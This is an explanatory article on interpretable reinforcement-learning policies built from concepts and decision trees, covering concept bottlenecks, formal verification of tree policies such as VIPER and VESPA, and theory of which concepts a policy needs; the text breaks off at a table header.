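# Reinforcement-learning policies built from human-understandable concepts and decision trees

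## How a policy built on concepts and a decision tree works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games and to control robots. The result of the training is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and its thousands or millions of numerical weights give a reader little idea of why the agent braked or turned. One line of research tries to make the policy readable from the start. Its inputs are concepts, which are variables with a meaning that a person understands, such as "door open" or "distance to the gate", and a small decision tree chooses the action. (The wider word for any input variable, whether or not a person can name it, is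 "feature".)

### The terms of reinforcement learning

At each step the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may contain less information than the state. For example, an image from a robot's front camera doesn't show what is behind the robot. The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. When the observation doesn't reveal the full state, the policy usually uses the history of observations or, for simplicity, only the latest one, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024).

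The agent's aim is a large sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward k steps further on carries the weight γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further on counts for about 37 percent of its face value. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted sum,

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ],

where the agent starts in s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. An agent that knew the best achievable Q for every action could act simply by picking the action with the highest one.

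Work in this literature often trains policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. The agent acts for a while under its current policy, estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that state, and makes the better actions more probable. To keep one batch of experience from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band around 1.

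### Two conditions for a readable policy

*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives two conditions for what it calls semantic interpretability. A person must both understand the policy's inputs and be able to follow the rule that leads from those inputs to the action.

A decision tree could test individual pixels. If the pixel in row 41, column 17 is brighter than 0.6, the tree takes the left branch, then tests the pixel in row 8, column 60, and continues until it reaches an action. A person could work through this tree by hand and get the right action every time, but still not know whether the robot was steering by the ball or by a shadow on the floor.

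A baseline in the 2025 paper has the opposite problem. The paper's system, iTRACE, describes the Atari game Skiing with seven named features: the horizontal positions of the two poles of the next gate, the gate's vertical position, the two coordinates of the nearest tree, and the skier's horizontal position and speed. In the baseline, these seven numbers feed an ordinary neural network, which the paper classes as uninterpretable. A reader can check the inputs, but the network mixes them through layers of weighted sums, so it contains no readable rule such as "if the gate is to the left, steer left".

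*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as simulatable if a person can carry out its computation, and decomposable if each of its parts, including its inputs, makes intuitive sense. The pixel tree is simulatable if it is small, but it is not decomposable. Glanois and colleagues add that simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A very deep tree may be too large for anyone to work through, while a network with a few hidden nodes may be small enough. Simulatability also depends on the reader, since what an engineer finds clear may mean little to a legislator. Knowing that a system uses a decision tree is therefore not enough to tell whether anybody can read it.

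### A worked example

Here is an invented example. A robot stands on a grid and has to find a ball. At each step it can turn left, turn right or move one square forward. Its policy uses two concepts, "ball visible" and "wall ahead", each of which is 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and this tree:

- Ball visible? If no, turn left.
- If yes: wall ahead? If yes, turn right. If no, move forward.

Suppose the camera image shows bare floor. The concept predictor, the model or program that turns an image into concept values, outputs ball visible = 0 and wall ahead = 0. The answer at the root is no, so the robot turns left, and the value of "wall ahead" is not used. Now suppose the image shows the ball at the upper left and a short stretch of wall directly in front. Both concept values are 1, so the answers at the root and the second test are both yes, and the robot turns right.

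The tree has a defect that can make the robot turn back and forth forever. If turning right takes the ball out of view, "ball visible" drops to 0 and the robot turns left. It then faces the wall and the ball exactly as before, so it turns right again and the cycle repeats. Because the tree has only three leaves, a reader can find this loop in a minute without running the robot. In a neural network, testers would probably find the same defect only if a test run happened to start in a position that triggers it.

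One fix is to give the tree a little memory by letting it test the previous step's concept values along with the current ones. *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with trees trained for robot manipulation tasks such as brewing coffee, where the tree picks the next skill and a separate controller carries it out. The same change would let the invented robot distinguish "the ball has just gone out of view" from "no ball so far" and move forward past the wall in the first case. Concept values in *ConceptTree* are numbers between 0 and 1, so each node compares one concept with a threshold, and the reason for a decision is the list of comparisons on the path from the root to the leaf.

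Trees learned in actual training look similar but have a few more inputs. For a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball, iTRACE uses the ball's two coordinates, whether it is visible, and whether the way is blocked ahead, to the left and to the right. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability* illustrates a case in which no ball is in view and no wall is near, and the learned tree turns the agent left, as in the invented example. When no ball is in view, the coordinates take the placeholder value (0, −5). A test on the ball's second coordinate can therefore work as a visibility test without looking like one, so a reader has to know how the designers coded a feature as well as its name.

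### The concept bottleneck

In the example, one part of the policy maps the image to concepts and the other maps the concepts to an action. This design is called a concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to a list of concept values and f maps those values to the output. The input can affect the output only through the concept values. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the same form for a policy, π(s) = f(g(s)), where the output is an action or a probability for each action.

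Koh and colleagues worked with still images. Their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and identified bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing color. The models lost little accuracy by basing their decisions on the concepts. When both parts were trained together, the error on the X-ray grade was 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network, and 19.9 percent of birds were misidentified, against 17.5 percent. It is uncertain how far this carries over to agents, because an agent's mistake changes what it observes next and a misread X-ray does not. Also, f need not be readable, and for the X-rays it was a small neural network. A bottleneck with well-chosen concepts makes the inputs to f readable, but making the decision rule readable as well requires replacing f with something like a tree.

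The bottleneck lets a person correct a concept value by hand and have the policy decide again, without retraining. If the concept predictor of the invented robot outputs "ball visible = 1" for a red lamp, with no wall ahead, an operator can set the value to 0, and the robot turns left instead of driving toward the lamp. Koh and colleagues point out that this method fails if there is a side channel, for instance if f also receives the raw image. Correcting the concept would then no longer remove the lamp's influence, because the lamp would still be in the image.

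Such an edit changes a number inside the model without changing anything in the world. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper on concept bottlenecks, lists editing the raw input to switch a concept on or off as a separate case. Overwriting a concept value tests only f, while removing the lamp from the picture tests g and f together.

All of this assumes that the number named "ball visible" tracks whether a ball is visible. Koh and colleagues measure this by the accuracy of the concept values on images held back from training, though a skewed set of images can hide a predictor's reliance on a spurious cue. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) analyzed trained bottleneck models and found predicted concepts that did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The analysis used methods that explain a network after training, which have their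 own problems.

### Explanations made after training

The more common approach is to leave an unreadable policy as it is and explain it afterwards. Glanois and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which is a property of the model, from explainability, which comes from a separate procedure, usually applied to the finished model. For agents with image inputs, a standard procedure is to compute a saliency map, a heat map that marks the image regions with the most influence on the network's output.

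In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and found that only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind by changing the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a popular claim is that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. The map does highlight the tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included, the strength of the highlight changed with the location. It should not have changed if the tunnel itself were the cause. In the game Amidar, the map marked the displayed score as important. When the researchers manipulated the score in four ways, the agent played worse, to differing degrees, while the highlight stayed nearly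 the same. The tests show that the same map is compatible with quite different behavior, but they cover only two games and one type of agent, so they cannot show how often saliency maps mislead.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a neural-network agent that scored well at Pong. A map of which parts of the image mattered to the agent suggested sensible reasons for its moves, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer catch the ball. The opponent in Pong constantly follows the ball, so an agent can get by on watching the opponent. The map did not show how the agent used the parts of the image it highlighted to choose its moves.

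One also cannot count on finding the concepts inside a network that has already been trained. When Koh and colleagues used a simple linear model to read bird attributes from an ordinary network, they got 9.3 percent of them wrong, compared with 3.4 percent for a concept bottleneck model.

In a tree over concepts, the path from root to leaf is the computation that turns concept values into an action, so it explains that step exactly. This is an advantage over a saliency map, but it covers only the tree, f. When the observations are images, the concept predictor, g, is usually a neural network. The trace "ball visible, no wall ahead, move forward" shows exactly how the concept values led to the action, but not how g computed those values from the image.

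### Where the concepts come from

The oldest way to supply the concepts is to write them by hand. Delfosse and colleagues start from a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colors, and use handwritten functions to compute relations such as distance and speed. The code defines each concept, so its meaning is as certain as it can be. However, a person has to think of the right functions, and the method needs a source for the object list. Delfosse and colleagues used software that extracts the list from the game, so they did not have to recognize the objects in the image.

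A concept predictor can also learn from human labels, such as the radiologists' assessments of concepts in the X-rays. Human labeling is expensive for agents, however. Ye and colleagues note that an agent may go through millions or billions of steps in training, and that earlier methods for concept-based policies assumed a concept label for every step. Labeling a batch at the beginning doesn't solve this, because the policy reaches new situations as it improves.

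The newest source is a foundation model, a large pre-trained model for general use, and specifically a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text or code. In iTRACE, a VLM names the features and writes the code to measure them. Wen and colleagues use a language model to propose the concepts and a VLM to label whether each concept holds in each training image. A smaller predictor learns from these labels, so the robot runs without the VLM. This saves most of the human labor, but possibly no person has checked whether the values match the names. When Ye and colleagues tried a VLM as the labeler, it worked well in some environments and poorly in others.

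### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Claims about these policies rest on very different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can cover every state in a given set, which testing cannot do, but it applies to a model of the environment, and a proof about the tree alone takes the concept values as given. Theory can derive which concepts a policy needs to act well if the environment meets the theory's assumptions. Training experiments measure reward, but a policy can earn a high reward without anyone understanding it; *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability* acknowledges that it did not evaluate interpretability directly and uses performance as a stand-in. Checking whether "ball visible" means what its name suggests requires tests of the concept values themselves, and those tests are only as good as the labels and images behind them. A case report like the one on Pong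 shows that a failure or a successful repair can happen, but not how often. Only a study with people can show whether seeing an agent's tree helps them predict or correct its behavior, and the results apply most directly to the participants and tree sizes studied.

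## Formal proofs about decision-tree policies

Verification means proving mathematically that a policy satisfies a stated property for every state in a given set. Researchers have produced such proofs for small decision-tree policies since at least 2018, and the geometry of a tree makes these proofs possible.

### Why a tree is easier to verify than a network

A crisp tree has a hard yes-or-no test at each node, which compares one feature with one threshold. A path from the root to a leaf therefore sets upper and lower limits on features, and the states within those limits form a box (a rectangle if there are two features). Within each box, the policy takes one fixed action or, in some trees, applies one short linear formula. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) likewise defines a decision tree as a partition of the input space with one output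 for each part.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a robot never drives forward when the wall is less than 0.3 meters away. A program checks whether the box of any leaf whose action is "forward" overlaps the region where the distance is below 0.3 meters. A tree with 16 leaves needs at most 16 checks, and each check compares a few numbers.

A neural network also divides its input space into regions, but there can be vastly more of them. In a ReLU network, the most common kind in this literature, each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once the case is fixed for every node, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. With n nodes there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned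 aircraft, each with 300 such nodes and therefore up to about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their algorithm delays splitting into cases as long as possible, and in practice it could ignore many of the nodes. They used it to prove, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Katz and colleagues also showed that no algorithm is likely to be fast on every network. They proved that, given linear limits on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs, deciding whether any input satisfies both is NP-complete. Their proof builds networks that evaluate logical formulas, so finding out whether such an input exists would also settle whether the formula can be true. No known algorithm for an NP-complete problem avoids an explosion in running time in the worst case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

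For a tree, answering the same question takes one small linear program per leaf, and computers solve these quickly. So no method can quickly turn every ReLU network into a small equivalent tree unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. Conversion can still help with particular networks, and *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses it as a step before verification.

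Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees and neural networks on questions about a single decision. The models take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no answer. The networks are ordinary layered networks (multilayer perceptrons) with ReLU nodes.

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Multilayer perceptron |
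|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required: can flipping at most k features change the answer? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check sufficient reason: do these feature values settle the answer, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count completions: with some features fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason: do some k or fewer of the feature values settle the answer? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

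An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The class coNP consists of the problems in NP with their yes and no answers swapped. Complexity theorists believe that #P-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than the problems in either class.

The minimum change takes a single pass through the tree, from the leaves up. A leaf with a different answer from the current one gets the score 0, and a leaf with the same answer gets infinity. Each node above then takes the smaller of two numbers: the score of the branch that the current feature value selects, or the score of the other branch plus 1. The score at the root is the smallest number of features to flip. (This assumes that no path tests the same feature twice.)

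Only the query in the last row stays hard for trees. In the invented robot example from the previous section, "ball visible = no" alone is a sufficient reason for turning left, since the value of "wall ahead" makes no difference. The path from root to leaf is always a sufficient reason, but it may contain tests that do not matter for the decision, and finding the shortest reason in a large tree can be very hard. So even a policy that anyone can trace by hand may give longer explanations than necessary.

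*Even-if Explanations* (2024) also found that determining how many features can change while the decision stays the same is easier for trees than for multilayer perceptrons. All of these are worst-case results about one decision at a time. Barceló and colleagues say that their formal measure agrees with the common view that trees are easier to interpret, but that it is not the definitive notion of interpretability.

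### A proof with reachable sets

Checking single decisions cannot settle whether a robot will ever hit a wall, because each action changes the state in which the next decision falls. Reachability analysis follows all the possible states at once. Let S₀ be the set of starting states, π the policy, and f the rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next. The reachable set after i + 1 steps is

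Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }.

The policy is safe for n steps if none of the sets S₀ to Sₙ contains an unsafe state.

Here is an invented system small enough to work through by hand. The state is one number, x. The tree has a single test. If x is at most 0.5, it adds 0.2 to x, and otherwise it subtracts 0.2. The starting state can be anywhere in [0.4, 0.6].

- The threshold splits the starting set into [0.4, 0.5] and (0.5, 0.6], where the round bracket means that 0.5 itself belongs only to the first piece.
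- In step 1, the first piece moves up to [0.6, 0.7] and the second moves down to (0.3, 0.4].
- In step 2, [0.6, 0.7] lies above the threshold and moves down to [0.4, 0.5], while (0.3, 0.4] lies below it and moves up to (0.5, 0.6].

After two steps, the reachable set is the starting set again, so the same sets keep repeating. This proves that x stays within [0.3, 0.7] forever from each of the infinitely many points in the starting set.

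Under real dynamics, the states reached from a box rarely form another box, so a verifier usually computes a box that certainly contains them all but may be slightly too big. If these enlarged boxes contain no unsafe states, neither do the true sets, so a proof of safety remains valid. But if the proof fails, the policy may still be safe.

Suppose the verifier in the example widens each interval by 0.01 on each side at every step. After two steps, the intervals are [0.38, 0.52] and [0.48, 0.62]. Together they are larger than the starting set, so the proof no longer works. Both intervals also now cross the threshold, so the tree splits them into four.

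In this case, the proof works with a different starting set. One enlarged step from [0.29, 0.71] leads to [0.48, 0.71] and [0.29, 0.52], which both lie inside [0.29, 0.71], so a system that starts in this set can never leave it. Such a set is called an invariant set, and finding one is a standard way to prove that a property holds for an unlimited number of steps.

Long proofs take a lot of computation because of the repeated cutting. A tree with L leaves can cut every piece into as many as L smaller ones at each step, so there may be Lᵗ pieces after t steps. With 16 leaves and ten steps, that is about a trillion. Most of them are usually empty, but the advantage of trees in the one-step results above does not guarantee that a proof about a long run will be quick to compute.

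One can also encode all the steps in a single large formula and give it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The property is proved if no assignment of values violates it. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* describes both approaches and notes that computing reachable sets in short stages is often more tractable, but that the excess from each stage carries over into the next.

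### VIPER: imitate a network, then verify the tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) applied these ideas to policies learned by reinforcement learning. At the time it was hard to train a tree directly, though later methods do so by gradient descent. An existing method that refitted a tree at every training step reached a reward of only 104.3 out of 200 on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart must balance an upright pole, even after 200,000 training runs. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, instead trains a neural network and then has a tree imitate it, which is a form of distillation.

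A tree trained only on the states the network visits will make some mistakes, and these take it to states the network never reached. VIPER therefore works in rounds, following an earlier imitation method, DAgger. The network acts in the environment in the first round, and the latest tree acts in each later round. In every round, VIPER labels each visited state with the action the network would take, and a standard algorithm fits a new tree to all the data collected so far. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree.

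VIPER adds a weight for each state s,

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where V and Q are the network's value and action value. This is the reward that the worst possible action would cost. Say that the ball in Pong is still far away and the three actions are worth 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8. The weight is then 0.2, and a wrong move hardly matters. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the actions are worth 9, 1 and 0, the weight is 9. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so a small tree spends its few tests on the states where a mistake is costly.

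Bastani and colleagues use a chain of states to show that how often a policy agrees with the network can be a very misleading measure of how good the policy is. The best policy moves left along the chain until it reaches one particular state, where it moves down to collect the full reward. A policy that always moves left agrees with the best policy everywhere except in that state, but earns nothing. A policy that always moves right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward, because the right end of the chain has a slightly smaller reward.

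The weights made a large difference to tree size. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 out of 21, they needed 127 and 3,459. Bastani and colleagues also prove a better bound than DAgger's on how much reward the imitator loses, but the bound assumes a convex training problem. Fitting a tree is not convex, so VIPER is a heuristic version without that guarantee.

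#### Robustness in Atari Pong

The 769-node tree for Atari Pong takes as input the ball's position and velocity and several variables for the paddle's motion. Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics, so they could not prove anything about whole games. They instead proved robustness for individual decisions, meaning how far all the variables can move from a given state before the action might change. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the distance from the state to the leaf's box, and the shortest of these distances is the robustness.

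They did this for five random states. Each computation took just under 2.9 seconds, and the distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. For comparison, they trained a network on the same variables and applied Reluplex at the same five states. Four of the runs took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the fifth had not finished after an hour. Reluplex was also less precise, giving the distance to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. The comparison covers only five states and uses a tool from 2017. The tree computation took longer, 36 to 40 seconds, on DAgger's larger tree.

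#### A toy Pong that never loses

To prove a property of whole games, Bastani and colleagues wrote a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. They wanted to show that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the court, it returns there. If this is true, it applies again after each return, so the player never loses. The court is 20 units high and the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step, so they only had to examine 40 steps.

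The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. They could add one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or lengthen the paddle by one unit. With either repair, the solver proved that the policy never loses. Every verification task took just under 5 seconds.

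The original network did not fail in this case, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they had no way of knowing whether it failed in others.

#### Cart-pole: ten steps, and stability

In one cart-pole task, the cart must move right without letting the pole fall. A three-node tree was enough to earn a perfect reward. The solver proved in 1.5 seconds that the extracted policy keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics.

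In the other task, the cart only has to balance the pole. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the system is stable, meaning that it settles back to the upright position from any state close enough to it. The first tree they extracted again earned a perfect reward, but neither it nor the network it came from was stable. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, so wobbling forever didn't reduce it. They then extracted a new tree from a classical control method designed for stability. This tree had three nodes, with a linear formula for the force at each leaf.

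The proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. Finding one took 3.9 seconds, and the proof covers all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of its value at the goal. It applies only to the leaf that contains the upright position, and it uses a degree-5 polynomial approximation of the true equations of motion.

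### VESPA: train on the failed proofs

A ten-step proof gives little assurance that a CartPole policy will keep the pole up for hundreds of steps. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended the horizon to 200 steps. They began by examining six tree-based policies for CartPole, three of them VIPER trees. The agent receives a reward for every step until the pole leans too far or the cart leaves the track, so the reward covers the safety condition completely. All six policies had nearly the maximum return of 500 and passed verification for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27.

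A failed verification can be a false alarm, so the researchers also looked for real failures by simulation. For one of the VIPER trees, 12 out of 100 million random starting states led to a failure before step 200. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing such a failure.

A verifier that only reports "unsafe" is of limited help to someone who needs a safe policy. VESPA uses the failed proof to improve the tree, in a loop:

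1. **Split.** The verifier starts with a box of starting states and cuts it along the thresholds of the tree, so that each piece lies in one leaf and has one action.
2. **Move.** It applies the environment's dynamics to each piece. For CartPole it uses interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper limits in place of single numbers, and encloses the result in a new box.
3. **Discard.** If a piece lies entirely inside another piece with the same action, the verifier drops it. This loses nothing, since the larger piece covers it.
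4. **Check.** If no piece contains an unsafe state, the verifier goes on to the next step. If all 200 steps pass, the policy is proven safe.
5. **Trace back.** If a piece does contain unsafe states, it is too late to train there, because the pole has already fallen. VESPA reverses the recorded actions, ten steps for CartPole, to find the region that led to the failure.
6. **Fine-tune.** Training with PPO resumes. Half of the episodes start in the traced-back regions and half in the usual starting states, so that the tree does not forget what it could already do. The verifier then examines the new tree.

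König and colleagues applied the loop to trees of depth 7 that had been safe for an average of 63.8 steps before the first possible violation. Over 48 runs, the average rose to at least 92.7 steps. A control that trained further from the usual starting states, without the traced-back regions, reached 85.2 steps. VESPA reached about the same level after two rounds of training as the control did after ten.

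The figure of 92.7 is a lower bound, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs. For the same reason, no run ended with a proof for all 200 steps. The trees were not a random sample either, because König and colleagues left out 13 training runs whose trees did not receive an "unsafe" verdict before memory ran out. The improvement came with a drop in average return, from 496 to 423 with VESPA and to 477 in the control, probably because the fine-tuning episodes ended at step 200 while the return covers 500 steps.

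König and colleagues obtained complete proofs for the second task, MountainCarContinuous. In this task, a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to swing back and forth until it reaches the top. The proofs show that it gets there within 200 steps from every permitted starting position. The car's position and velocity depend strongly on each other, and boxes lose that connection, so König and colleagues used zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes that can lean diagonally. They divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals.

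None of the 12 initial policies was safe. On average, the verifier could prove success for 55.7 percent of the starting intervals. After at most five rounds, VESPA had a policy with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, and the average return rose from 84 to 92. The control succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the success came from further training and repeated verification, though the counterexamples also contributed.

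Very few of the failed proofs in MountainCarContinuous were false alarms. In a coarser division of the starting positions, 98.6 percent of the intervals without a proof contained a real episode that missed the goal. In CartPole, the median excess at each step is at most 0.02 percent of a box's width, but it accumulates. König and colleagues cut the part of the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all of the smaller boxes passed beyond the original point of failure. The number of verified steps can therefore understate how long a CartPole policy is safe.

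VESPA checks the state only when the policy acts, so a system could in principle leave the safe region and return between checks. König and colleagues cite Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), who covered the time between actions by propagating reachable sets through tree policies in continuous time. König and colleagues report that related proofs for the mountain car, including that one, started from only 15 to 30 percent of the permitted positions. They also cite Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), who group states by logical conditions and so obtain reachable sets for an unlimited horizon.

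### How much of the advantage over networks remains

Network verifiers have improved much since the comparison with Reluplex. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared current tools on networks trained for aircraft collision avoidance, CartPole, a lunar lander and another control task. The tools that scaled best compute upper and lower limits on a network's output from limits on its input. They split the problem further only where the output limits are too loose, rather than working through all the cases.

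Some tools also map the whole region of states in which a network acts unsafely. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to do this, while an approximate method covered 90.8 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, with no measured error. VIPER's timings from 2018 therefore do not show how large the gap is today. Marzari and colleagues cover only neural policies, so their results do not show how trees would compare on the same tasks.

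Those comparisons concern single decisions, where network verification is most mature. For runs of many steps, Marzari and colleagues find no standard benchmarks and name scalability as the main bottleneck. Bacci and Parker (2022) still proved properties of such runs in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for networks that choose their actions at random with learned probabilities. They group similar states, compute the lowest and highest probability of every action in each group, and use these to derive an upper limit on the chance of reaching a failure within k steps. When the limit is too high to be useful, they split the groups and try again. Because the policy itself is random, a limit on risk may be the strongest guarantee one can ask for.

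Long runs are also difficult to verify for trees, because the thresholds keep splitting the reachable set into more pieces. The trees in VESPA's experiments had at most 128 leaves and four variables, and the verifier still ran out of memory. Harder tasks can need far bigger trees. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and came close to the network's reward (4,014 against 4,189), but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. A small crisp tree is the better choice for a proof, but it is unclear whether this is still true of a tree large enough for a difficult task.

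For both kinds of policy, a proof about a run requires knowing the dynamics, the exact rule for how the world responds to each action. Marzari and colleagues list this requirement as an open problem, because real systems face disturbances and never match their models exactly. Bastani and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for most robots, whose makers have such models.

### The variables in the proofs

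None of the proofs described here covers the concept predictor. Most are about variables that a simulator supplies, such as the angle of the pole or the position of the car. These variables count as concepts because they have a clear meaning, but they did not have to be recognized in an image. The robustness result for Atari Pong comes closest to covering a policy that works from images, since a program extracted its variables from the game's images. The proof starts from those variables and shows that the action stays the same if the ball's position shifts by less than a certain amount. It does not show how far a change in the image could shift the extracted position.

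Concepts such as "ball visible" raise another problem for reachability analysis. One-step properties are still easy to check. For example, the invented robot's tree shows that the robot never moves forward when "wall ahead" is 1. But to compute the next reachable set, a verifier must determine which concept values can follow from the current ones. If the robot sees no ball and turns left, the next value of "ball visible" depends on the ball's position, which the two concepts do not record. The verifier would have to allow both values at every step, so it could never prove that the robot finds the ball.

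## Theory of which concepts a policy needs

A policy that receives only concept values must act the same way in all states that share those values. For example, the invented robot from the first section drives forward whenever it sees the ball and no wall, even if the ball is so far to the left that the robot will drive past it. Adding the concept "ball on the left" would fix this. But each extra concept gives a reader more to keep track of, so a designer wants only the concepts whose absence would lower the reward.

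In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) treat the choice of concepts as a problem of state abstraction. This older branch of reinforcement-learning theory studies which states an agent can treat as one and what it loses by doing so.

### When two states can share the same concept values

If states that need different actions always differ in at least one concept, then an optimal policy based on those concepts exists, but an agent may still fail to learn it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example. The agent first chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state where the agent can then receive 3. The other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where it can then receive at most 1. The same action is best in both later states, so an optimal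 policy can treat them as one. But an agent that learns a single value for the merged states expects the same future reward after either first action. It therefore chooses the immediate reward of 1 and receives 2 in total instead of 3.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) gives an example with two states where action α is the best choice in both. When the states are merged, action β looks better because it takes the agent to the higher-reward state more often. This example works for discount factors below 0.4, and according to the paper, other examples cover every discount factor below 1.

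Raman and colleagues therefore also compare how much each action is worth. They define the Q-distance between two states s and s′ as the largest difference in value for any action,

D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states with the same concept values. If ε is 0, the concepts merge two states only if each action has the same Q-value in both.

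### The bound on lost reward

Raman and colleagues use a theorem that Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) give in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. From any starting state, a policy based on the concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy that sees the full state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors add up in two ways. Merging states shifts the estimated action values by at most ε/(1 − γ), since small errors at each step accumulate over the future. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate can then lose up to twice that amount with each decision, and these losses accumulate over all later decisions.

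The bound is very weak with realistic numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100. With an ε of 0.1, a thousandth of that maximum, the bound allows a loss of 2,000 and so guarantees nothing. It is informative only if ε is below 0.005, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires an ε of 0.0005. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the largest possible value.

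Part of this weakness is unavoidable. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied a closely related bound and constructed problems in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to it. In these problems, the learner weights all states in a merged group equally, even those it almost never visits. If the weights match how often the policy visits each state, one factor of 1/(1 − γ) disappears, but Van Roy knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find such a solution. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) later presented an algorithm whose lasting loss per step is proportional to ε. If the constant of proportionality were 1, an ε of 0.1 would reduce the return by about 10 out of 100. This result holds for that algorithm, but Raman and colleagues train their policies with PPO.

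### A loop of four states

Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with four states arranged in a loop, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. Any action earns a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. A discount factor of 0.9 fits their results. The policy may use only one of two concepts, "the number is even" or "the number is divisible by three".

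With the parity concept, the agent stays in odd states and moves right from even ones. Staying in a rewarding state forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting in an even state delays the rewards by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. No policy can do better, even with full knowledge of the state.

With the other concept, the agent can recognize state 3 and stay there, but it has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best policy is to keep moving in one direction, such as right, until it reaches state 3.

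| Starting state | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by three" |
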